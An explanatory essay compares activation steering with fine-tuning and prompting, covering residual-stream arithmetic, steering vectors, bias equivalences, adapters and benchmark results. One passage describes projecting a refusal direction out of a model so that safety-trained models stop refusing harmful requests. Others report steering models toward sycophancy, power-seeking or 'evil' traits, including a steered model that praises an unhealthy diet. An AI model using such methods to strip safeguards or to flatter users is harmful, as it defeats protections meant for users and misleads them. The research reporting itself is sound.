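# Activation steering as an alternative to fine-tuning, and what it shows about embedding spaces

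## Changing a trained model through its weights, its prompt or its activations

Most developers change a trained language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to adjust some or all of its weights, the stored numbers (often billions of them) that otherwise stay the same from one use to the next. Prompting changes the input text and leaves the weights as they are. Activation steering keeps the same weights and prompt but edits the activations, the lists of numbers the model computes afresh for each token at each layer. The rest of the computation then continues from the edited values, which changes what the model writes.

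In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to choosing a different starting point on it, and steering to deflecting the path across it. They want researchers to treat steering as a way of adapting models, whereas most had treated it as a tool for studying them. How much steering can do depends on what the path consists of, so it helps to trace one through a model.

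### One token's route through a transformer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all current models do this with a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design but different weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in full. As an example, we can follow the last token of the text "The capital of France is" through the layers.

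The model starts from a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "is", called the token's input embedding, holds d numbers, where d is the width of the model. This width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The row is identical in every sentence that contains "is", so it holds no information about France.

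Everything else arrives by addition. The model carries a running vector h for each token, and every layer computes something from h and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream, and they speak of layers "reading" from it and "writing" to it. Each layer makes two additions:

- The attention block has several heads. For the token "is", a head computes a matching score with each position up to and including its own and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the activations at those positions in proportion to the weights, after multiplying them by a learned matrix. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so anything about "France" that reaches the position of "is" comes this way.
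- The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies h by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number that comes out, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to d numbers.

Each block works on a normalised copy of h, which the model has rescaled to a standard size. After L layers the final vector is a plain sum, an identity that appears as a formal proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026):

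h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the input embedding, and a_l and m_l are what attention and the MLP added at layer l. To predict the next token, the model compares h_L with a set of unembedding vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token w is the dot product of h_L and the token's unembedding vector u_w (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates every score and divides each result by their sum. The model samples a token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

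Steering can work because of this additive design. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Adding a vector αv to h at a middle layer has a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect changes the score of each token w by α(v·u_w), ignoring the final normalisation. The indirect effect arises because every later layer computes its own addition from the changed h, and attention carries the change to later tokens. This effect passes through many nonlinear steps, and nobody can work it out from v alone.

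The residual stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the 17th number in an activation to mean anything by itself, and researchers look for meaning in directions, which are combinations of all d numbers.

Within one model, "embedding space" can therefore refer to the space of input embeddings, the space of activations at some layer, or the space of unembedding vectors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while others learn two. Elhage and colleagues observe that the direct path from input embedding to unembedding helps predict common word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so the unembedding must do more than reverse the embedding. Steering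 mostly happens in the activation space of a middle layer, and its results are primarily evidence about that space.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning methods differ in the signal they learn from and in the numbers they adjust, and one can mostly combine the two choices freely.

Fine-tuning methods differ in the training signal they use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the responses they want. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce an error measure (the loss), makes those responses more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and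 rejected answers without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the probabilities the model initially gave them.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, which is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

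Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) freezes every weight and trains small functions that edit the activations at chosen layers and positions, so it works like steering despite its name. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling models, lists one version of ReFT among its fine-tuning baselines and a simpler version, which learns a single direction, among its steering methods. This split seems fair, since the boundary between fine-tuning and steering is blurry.

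### Adding a vector

The basic steering operation is one line:

h ← h + αv

Activation steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. Since v does not depend on the input, every activation that receives it moves by the same amount in the same direction.

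The most common way to compute v is to take a difference in means. Researchers collect texts that show some behaviour (positive) and texts that do not (negative), record the model's activations on both sets at one layer, average each set, and subtract the negative mean from the positive one. For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the positive texts give (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the negative texts give (0, 1) and (2, −1), the means are (3, 1) and (1, 0), so v = (2, 1). If a new text gives h = (1, 1), steering at strength 0.5 adds (1, 0.5), and h becomes (2, 1.5). The later layers then process this value as they would any other activation.

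At strength 1, adding this kind of vector moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one, as in (1, 0) + (2, 1) = (3, 1). This gives the strength a natural scale, at least for vectors that haven't been rescaled.

### History: from word arithmetic to steering vectors

The idea is older than transformers. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues trained simple networks that gave each word one fixed vector, then used arithmetic on the vectors to answer analogies. King − Man + Woman was closest to Queen. In a companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Madrid − Spain + France was closest to Paris. The results were good, but not as clean as these famous examples suggest. On a test of nearly 20,000 such questions, one of the first paper's two new designs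 got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones right. Mikolov and colleagues also excluded each question's own words from the search, so the result only had to be closer to Queen than to the remaining words.

Researchers working on image generators later found similar directions, such as one that added a smile to a face. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues applied the arithmetic to language models in a method called Activation Addition. An expanded version of their paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), describes how they ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the model's activations while it processed other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a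 declaration of love. Turner and colleagues were surprised that activations from separate runs could be combined this way, since the model had not been trained for it.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B, one of which stands for the behaviour being studied. They recorded the activation at that letter. If A stands for the behaviour about as often as B does, the difference between the letters themselves roughly cancels in the average, and what remains should have more to do with the behaviour. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at strength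 2, Llama 2 7B called eating only dessert a great idea, while at strength −2 it recommended a balanced diet.

### Layer, position and strength

Steering requires choosing where to add the vector and how much of it to add, and the results depend heavily on both choices.

Steering usually works best at a middle layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. Activations for and against a behaviour began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model, sometimes suddenly. For refusal, the clusters were visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, also got their best results near layer 14 in 32-layer models. They suggest that early layers are still processing the question, while late ones are already settling on an answer letter. The best layer may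 depend on the behaviour being changed. When Turner and colleagues steered the small model GPT-2-XL to talk about weddings, the effect was present at the first layer and peaked at layer 6.

Position means which tokens receive the vector. The original version of Activation Addition adds it near the start of the prompt and relies on attention to carry the effect to later tokens. Contrastive Activation Addition adds it at every token after the user's prompt, so it affects each new token directly. The vector can also be added at different places within a layer, such as the output of the attention block, though Cui and Chen found the residual stream to be the strongest and most stable target.

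Increasing the steering strength helps only up to a point. Cui and Chen found that accuracy rose and then fell as strength increased, with the best results near 1, which fits the natural scale of a difference in means. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers because larger ones made the text worse, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers. Normalisation probably explains part of this. Each block rescales its copy of h to a standard size, so when αv is very large, it makes up most of the rescaled vector, and everything else the model had computed about the text shrinks in proportion.

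Strengths from different papers are not comparable, however, because the effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector v. Activation Addition typically uses coefficients between 3 and 20. Wu and colleagues first rescale most of their vectors to length one, then multiply them by the largest activation they have observed for the concept.

Steering vectors are practical because they are small and easy to remove. Cui and Chen report that a steering vector for a model with 7 billion weights takes less than 10 kilobytes, while an adapter from QLoRA (a memory-saving form of LoRA) takes about 50 megabytes. A user can keep many vectors and switch them on and off between requests. However, steering requires access to the model's activations, which a service that only returns text does not provide.

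### Other vectors, and taking a direction out

Besides a difference in means, a steering vector can be extracted from recorded activations using a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. A linear probe computes h·w plus a constant and checks the sign of the result, and its weight vector w can be used as v. The two methods can give different directions even on the same data, because a probe is fitted to separate the groups, while the difference in means points from one group's centre to the other's. In the example above, the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the groups is x + y = 2, which is perpendicular to (1, 1), whereas the difference in means is (2, 1). The data alone don't determine which direction is better for steering.

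Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply vectors without anyone naming a concept in advance. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a "feature", and its meaning has to be guessed from the texts on which it is active, now usually by another language model. To steer, one adds the feature's direction to h.

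One can also train the vector by freezing all the weights, adding v at the chosen layer, and using gradient descent to find the v that makes the desired responses most probable. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but training adjusts only the d numbers in v. The trained vector is the same for every input, unlike most ReFT edits, whose size or direction varies with h.

Removing a direction is a different operation from adding one. To project v out of h, one measures how much of h lies along v and subtracts exactly that:

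h ← h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

For h = (1, 1) and v = (2, 1), h·v is 3 and v·v is 5, so we subtract 3/5 of v from h and get (−0.2, 0.4). The dot product of the result with v is zero, as it is for any h. The input determines the size of the change, so there is no strength to tune.

Projecting v out of an activation sets its dot product with v to zero, which need not be neutral. In the example, the positive mean has a dot product of 7 with v and the negative mean has 2, so projection moves an activation past the typical negative case. In real models, projection can change behavior drastically. Ferrando and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Arditi and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions and projected it out of what every component writes to the residual stream. Models safety-trained to refuse harmful requests stopped refusing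 them.

### Reading and writing

A probe computes a number from an activation without changing it, while steering changes the activation. The same vector can do both, so it is easy to confuse claims about what the vector can detect with claims about what it can change.

A probe that predicts sentiment from a layer's activations with 95% accuracy shows that the layer contains information about sentiment. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this correlation does not show that the model uses the information for its predictions; later layers may be quite insensitive to the direction the probe found. Steering intervenes on the activations, so if the output changes, the change in activations caused it.

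To test whether steering worked, one should check the text the model writes rather than the probe's reading, because adding αw to an activation h raises the reading of a linear probe with weights w by α(w·w) whether or not anything else changes.

A vector that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the difference in means and the linear probe were almost tied at detecting concepts, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. SAEs use one vector to detect a feature and another to write it back into the activations.

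The usual explanation for why one fixed vector works on many inputs is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. If adding a vector changes the model's behaviour, that is consistent with the hypothesis, but it may also be consistent with other explanations.

How far can editing activations replace or assist fine-tuning in getting a model to behave as its developers intend? And when an edit works, what does it show about how the model's embedding spaces are organised?

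## When adding a vector is equivalent to changing the weights

Fine-tuning and steering act on different parts of a model, but for some edits the difference is only a matter of bookkeeping. A transformer's blocks consist largely of linear maps. Each one multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and, in many models, adds a fixed vector b called the bias, which training adjusts along with W. If we add αv to the input h of such a map, its output becomes

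W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv)

The left side describes steering. The right side leaves the input unchanged and adds αWv to the bias instead. The two sides are equal for every h, so steering at this point is equivalent to a very restricted weight change.

Adding the vector after the map is simpler, because αv then becomes part of the bias. This case matters in practice because each MLP block ends with a linear map whose output is added to the residual stream. Adding αv to the residual stream just after layer 14 has exactly the same effect as adding αv to the bias of layer 14's last matrix. If the model has no bias there, one can be added, starting from zero. A developer could therefore store a steering vector permanently in the model as d extra numbers. The two methods are equivalent only when steering is applied at every token, because a bias acts at every position. Contrastive Activation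 Addition does not meet this condition, since it does not steer the user's prompt.

The identity doesn't extend across a whole block. If N stands for normalisation and F for the rest of the block's computation, a block turns h into h + F(N(h)), and steering its input gives

h + αv + F(N(h + αv))

The vector now reaches the output both through F and along the skip connection, which carries h past the block unchanged. A new bias at the block's output could reproduce the vector's effect along the skip connection, but no fixed bias can reproduce its effect through F, because N rescales each activation according to its length. Adding a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 10 changes the normalised copy roughly ten times as much as adding it to an activation of length 100. F's own nonlinear steps also make the vector's effect depend on the activation.

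Adding any vector v, even a random one, is equivalent to changing a bias, so this equivalence is not evidence that models represent concepts as directions.

### Constant and input-dependent shifts

Changing the weight matrix by ΔW shifts the output for an input x by ΔWx, which generally varies with x, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift for every input. The less ΔWx varies across the inputs the model receives, the better a vector can approximate the weight change. Two small examples, both with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), illustrate this.

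If ΔW = [[1, 1], [0, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row, the shift is (1, 0) for both inputs, so adding the vector (1, 0) reproduces the weight change exactly. Adding that vector would not work for an input like (2, 0), which the weight change shifts by (2, 0).

If ΔW = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], the input (1, 0) gives a shift of (1, 0), and the input (0, 1) gives a shift of (0, −1). The single vector with the smallest total squared error is their average, (0.5, −0.5). Its squared error is 0.5 for each shift, for a total of 1. The squared lengths of the shifts add up to 2, so the best single vector recovers half of the change.

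By the same reasoning, the best constant vector for any number of inputs is the average shift, and its error is the variance of the shifts around that average. So a fixed vector can replace fine-tuning to the extent that fine-tuning shifts activations the same way on every input. That seems plausible for a uniform change of tone, but less so for arithmetic, where the useful shift presumably depends on the problem.

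LoRA falls between a fixed vector and an unrestricted weight change. A rank-one LoRA correction has the form pqᵀ and shifts the output by (q·x)p. The direction p is fixed, and only the amount q·x depends on the input. The matrix [[1, 1], [0, 0]] has this form, with p = (1, 0) and q = (1, 1). It added the same vector for both inputs because q·x was 1 for each.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put all of these edits into one formula, with separate strengths for the weight change and the bias change:

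output = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the options compare as follows:

| Edit | Shift at strength m | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix and bias | m(ΔWx + Δb) | about 16.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 8 | mBAx | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | mΔb | 4,096 |

Prompts may work in a similar way. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the context in a prompt acts on a block like a low-rank change to its weights. In architectures with residual connections, the context also acts like a change of bias, which is equivalent to adding a vector to the activations.

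Edits that share a formula may still behave differently, so Xu and colleagues compared them experimentally. They trained each type of edit at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to push the model towards a concept such as power-seeking, then varied the edit's strength, m. Each question had one answer that showed the concept and one that did not. They measured "preference" as the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Their measure of "utility", meant to capture general competence, is based on the sum of the two probabilities. Utility is a rough measure of competence because any other sensible answer counts as a failure.

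The curves looked much the same for vectors, LoRA and direct weight edits. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at small strengths and then flattened out, while utility peaked near strength zero and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it strays from that surface. They model preference as

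(km + c)·D(m) + e

where k measures how well the edit lines up with the model's preference direction, c and e are constants, and D(m) shrinks as the activation leaves the surface. The formula fitted most of the measured curves with an R² above 0.95. I'd be impressed with fewer moving parts: D has separate parameters for positive and negative strengths, which brings the total to nine adjustable numbers, and many smooth curves would fit that well. The similarity between the edits is better supported than the manifold explanation. It also applies only to edits of a single layer, which is far from fine-tuning a whole model.

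### Matching a fine-tuned model layer by layer

To find out when steering could reproduce full fine-tuning, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared small changes of both kinds inside an MLP. Most current models use a gated version:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adila and colleagues calculated, to first order, how the output responds to a small shift Δh in the input and to small changes in the three matrices. The two expressions have the same structure, with (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h from fine-tuning in place of W_gΔh and W_uΔh from steering. Fine-tuning also produces an extra term, (ΔW_d)m, from the change to the last matrix. A shift added after the MLP can supply this term.

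Adding a vector and changing the weights have the same structure only in a limited sense. A single shift Δh has to approximate the effect of changes to two different matrices, and the best Δh depends on h. Normalisation before the MLP adds another factor that depends on the activation.

Adila and colleagues then define what they call an oracle, the shift that turns the original model's activation into the fine-tuned model's:

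δh = h_FT − h_base

Let δh = h_FT − h_base be the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' hidden states at a given layer. Adding δh to h_base gives h_FT, so some steering intervention always matches fine-tuning at that layer. But computing δh requires the fine-tuned model, and δh varies with the token and its context. This oracle intervention is a target for judging where to apply a practical intervention and what that intervention should be able to depend on.

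A steering method can modify the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream, or it can modify the stream at the end of the block, when the stream contains the original h, the attention output and the MLP output. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP output was 40–70% of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer. They conclude that steering the MLP output covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning, because it misses the attention output and the skip connection.

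The 70% figure compares the sizes of two activations, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the fine-tuning change passes through the MLP. Adding a fixed vector v after the MLP or after the whole block gives the same result, because the two locations are separated only by a sum. Location matters when the shift is a function of the activation, because a function placed after the MLP can depend only on the MLP's output. If the MLP always outputs zero, for example, that function can only return a constant, whereas a function placed after the whole block can still depend on the rest of the residual stream.

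Moving to the end of the block could in principle lose something, since the MLP output is now mixed with everything else. Adila and colleagues prove that the best linear function of the block output imitates a linear function of the MLP output with a relative squared error of

Σ wᵢ sin²θᵢ

The weights wᵢ add up to one, and the angles θᵢ measure how differently the two signals vary across the data. The imitation is perfect when all the angles are zero and fails completely when they are all 90 degrees.

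Their practical method places a small trained function, or adapter, at the end of every block. It computes h + W₂φ(W₁h), where W₁ compresses the activation to eight numbers, W₂ expands it again, and φ can be nonlinear or do nothing. They compared it with LoRA, ReFT and full supervised fine-tuning on six tests covering common-sense questions, mathematics and a long-context task. They also tried a version that learns one fixed vector per layer. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of the four models:

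| Model | LoRA | ReFT | End-of-block adapter | Fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

On the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA scored 0.1 points above full fine-tuning and the fixed vectors 1.7 points below it. The adapters came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on every model while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. They clearly beat ReFT, but the Qwen row contradicts the claim that they consistently beat LoRA.

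These scores also don't show how much of fine-tuning's benefit each method recovered, because the comparison leaves out the untuned models. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 51.4%, barely better than guessing, so matching that score is no achievement.

In a separate test, Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 11.34% of comparisons when trained with the nonlinear adapter, 11.49% with full fine-tuning and 10.52% with the better LoRA setting. The standard errors were about half a point. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.7% with the adapter and 81.5% with LoRA.

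The adapters are the strongest evidence here that editing activations can substitute for fine-tuning, but they differ greatly from the steering vectors of the last section. Their shifts depend on the input, they act at every layer, and gradient descent trains them on the same labelled data as fine-tuning. Replacing them with fixed vectors lowers scores by two to four points on the three models in the table. Even a rank-one adapter, which can vary only how far it shifts activations along one direction per layer, did better than a fixed vector on three of the four models.

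### What each method can do that the other can't

A linear adapter at the end of a block can also make changes that fine-tuning the block cannot. Suppose a block computes x + F(x), where x and F(x) are single numbers. Fine-tuning the block's last matrix can rescale F(x), producing x + 3F(x) for example, but it cannot rescale x, because the skip connection has no weights. The adapter rescales the whole sum, so it can produce 2x + 2F(x). Producing 2x + 3F(x) requires both fine-tuning, to change F(x) to 1.5F(x), and the adapter, to then double the sum.

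This suggests training LoRA and an adapter together, which Adila and colleagues call joint adaptation. Their first attempts gained little because the two components learned much the same change. To prevent this, they forced the adapter's output directions to be perpendicular to LoRA's. Across nine combinations of model and task, the constrained version scored best three times, by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 points, and tied for best twice. On Winogrande with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger LoRA beat it by five points. The algebra shows that the combination is more expressive, but the practical benefit so far is small.

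### Turning weight changes into vectors

A developer who already has LoRA adapters for some behaviours may want steering vectors that imitate them. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive such vectors with calculus. They multiply each adapter's weight change ΔW_k by an adjustable strength s_k:

W(s) = W + s₁ΔW₁ + … + s_nΔW_n

At s = 0 this is the original model. As s₁ increases from 0, the activation at a given layer starts to move in the direction given by its derivative with respect to s₁. The derivatives for all n behaviours are the columns of a matrix called the Jacobian. Since these columns depend on the prompt, Kunda and colleagues average each one over many prompts and use the result as a steering vector. The same averaging gave (0.5, −0.5) in the worked example.

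Kunda and colleagues bound the approximation's two sources of error. The first is curvature, since the activation may not keep moving in a straight line as the strength s grows. The bound on this error grows with the square of s and with the size of the second derivatives. The second is that the derivative varies between inputs, while the added vector stays the same. The average squared error from using a single vector is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes from one input to another.

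The bound on input dependence can be very loose. In both worked cases L and Q equal √2, so the bound is 2, but the actual average error is 0.5 for the matrix [[1, 0], [0, −1]] and zero for [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. The bound is therefore the same for a weight change that a vector only half recovers as for one that it reproduces perfectly. Both bounds concern activations, so they don't measure how much of the behaviour will survive.

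To measure that, Kunda and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on three models of up to about 7 billion parameters to write with elaborate analogies, in bullet points, or in archaic and sophisticated language. They converted the adapters to vectors, applied the vectors at a single layer, individually and in every combination, and used trained classifiers to check whether each requested style appeared. The vectors succeeded 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for Contrastive Activation Addition and 30.3% for the best existing steering method. A modified way of merging the adapters, designed to keep the error terms small, raised the figure to 46.4%.

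The merged weight changes succeeded 78–80% of the time, so the vectors beat other steering methods but were much less effective than the weight changes they came from. The gap was largest for analogies, where vectors from the modified merge succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the corresponding weights. Perhaps a good analogy requires a different shift for each topic, whereas bullet points need much the same shift everywhere, though the experiment didn't test this.

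Part of the gap could have come from steering only one layer while the merged weights changed all of them. Steering every layer raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's success rate from 64.7% to 81.2%, compared with 92.4% for the merged weights. On Gemma-4-E2B it made little difference, and on Mistral-7B the success rate fell from 42.5% to 35.4%. For those two models, the first-order approximation clearly leaves out something important.

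### Turning vectors into weight changes

A change in weights can also be turned into a vector. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) found that subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives a "task vector" that can be added to or subtracted from the model's weights. Adding two such vectors to an image model preserved 98.9% of the accuracy on the two tasks. However, each task vector requires a fine-tuning run.

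Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, build a similar weight change from a steering vector instead. They compute v as a difference in means, scale it to length one, and record μ, the average input to the matrix they want to edit. The edit is a rank-one matrix:

ΔW = vrᵀ, where r = Σ sign(μ·eᵢ) σᵢeᵢ

The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, gives perpendicular input directions eᵢ of the matrix W and the factor σᵢ by which W stretches each one. For an input x, the edit moves the output along v by r·x.

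For example, let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. Its input directions are the two axes, with stretch factors 2 and 1. If the average input is μ = (3, −1), then r = (2, −1) and r·μ = 7, so the edit moves the output for the average input by 7 units along v. The signs in the formula ensure that r·μ is positive, but r·x can be negative for an individual input x. For x = (0, 1), r·x = −1, so the edit moves the output 1 unit in the direction opposite to v.

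Scaling r by the stretch factors gives the edit the same overall size as W, so a given strength setting is comparable across layers. The edits also add together as steering vectors do, exactly if they share one μ and approximately if each behaviour has its own μ.

Perin and colleagues edited the matrices at the end of the attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to increase or decrease three traits: evil, hallucination and sycophancy. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Llama's evil score started at 0 and rose to 14 with ordinary steering, 63 with the weight edit and 96 with a task vector from fine-tuning. The edit had the highest score of the training-free methods in five of six settings. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, never fell by more than 0.15 points.

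The differences were larger when Perin and colleagues prompted the models to show the traits and used the same methods in reverse to suppress them. Steering lowered Llama's evil score from 95 to 59, while the edit lowered it to 0.5. This comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because they kept each method at the strength that had worked best for *increasing* the trait. When they combined all three edits, every trait score in Llama fell below 2 and its mathematics score stayed slightly above the original. Combining the three steering vectors left higher trait scores and cut the mathematics score from 77 to 55.

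Perin and colleagues compared a steering vector with a weight edit made from it, at layer 16 of Llama and over the same range of strengths. The edit offered a better trade-off between the trait and MMLU accuracy, even when they steered at the exact place they had edited. They attribute this advantage to encoding the intervention in the weights.

The bias identity rules out the simplest reading of that explanation, which is that storing the vector in the weights helps by itself. A fixed vector has the same effect whether it is stored as a bias or added at runtime. At the same matrix, steering adds αv while the edit adds α(r·x)v, so they differ by the factor r·x and possibly in which tokens they affect. The edit may do better because it adds more of v for inputs that resemble the average and less for others. The same α may also produce changes of quite different sizes in the two methods. A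 direct test would replace r·x with its average, which would turn the edit back into a fixed vector.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also turns steering vectors into rank-one edits, but it chooses a separate size for the edit to each component of the model, with a limit on the total. In Perin and colleagues' tests, their own method usually changed traits more than steering did, but it lowered MMLU scores by four to five points when increasing traits in Llama. Neither method is simply equivalent to adding a vector, because both replace a constant shift with one that depends on the input.

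### Finding the vector

Showing that a good vector exists is much easier than finding one. The oracle and first-order steering both start from an already fine-tuned model or adapter, so neither removes the need for fine-tuning. The vector can instead be trained directly on supervised data, on preference pairs as in DPO, or on a reward as in reinforcement learning. This avoids the fine-tuning run but still requires training data and repeated passes through the model.

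Extracting a vector from recorded activations takes less compute than training one, but the result can be much worse. Xu and colleagues tested extracted and trained vectors at the same layer, so both had the same form and number of entries. On a multiple-choice test of psychopathic tendencies, where the unmodified models scored 50%, the difference in means, which is the usual extraction method, reached only 53% on Gemma and 55% on Qwen. A vector trained on supervised examples reached 97% on both. LoRA, trained on the same examples, reached 100% and 99%. A constant shift was therefore nearly sufficient for this task, but the difference in means did not produce it.

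Trained vectors may also work better than extracted ones for knowledge and reasoning, though the comparison is looser. Cui and Chen can extract a vector from a labelled dataset in about 100 seconds. Their vectors improved results on all 15 of their tests of bias, morality and alignment, but gave Llama-3.1-8B little or no consistent benefit on science questions and law-school admission problems. With Adila and colleagues' trained vectors, one for each layer, a Llama model of the same size scored 80.0% on one of those science tests, ARC Challenge, compared with 80.6% for full fine-tuning. The two experiments also steered different numbers of layers, so training may not account for the whole difference.

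## Head-to-head tests of steering, fine-tuning and prompting

Few experiments compare steering and fine-tuning fairly, with the same task, data and judge. Ostermann and colleagues note that studies usually compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. The main exception is AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, on which most steering methods did badly. Later papers report much better scores on AxBench, but the changes that produced those scores differ considerably between papers.

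### AxBench

AxBench measures whether a method can get a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written labels of SAE features. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B.

Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept while following an instruction, and half are ordinary answers from the model under test. Computing a difference in means requires both halves, while fine-tuning uses only the first. For prompting, a language model writes a request to include the concept, and this request goes before the user's instruction.

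The model then answers ten new instructions for each concept. A judge, also a language model, grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer graded 2, the top grade, on all three criteria scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2. If its concept grade drops to 1, the score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. If the concept grade drops to 0, the score is 0, although the ordinary average would still be 1.33. So a fluent answer that follows the instruction but never mentions the concept, or one that talks only about the concept and ignores the instruction, scores lower than an answer graded 1 on everything. This scoring especially hurts steering, because a higher steering strength always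 lowered the instruction grade in these tests, while a low strength may leave the concept out.

Steering did get one advantage over prompting and fine-tuning, which had no strength setting to tune. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

The table gives scores averaged over the four settings. The last column shows results from a separate test, in which each method had to detect whether a passage contained the concept. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random passage with the concept gets a higher reading than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

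| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (a low-rank form of ReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

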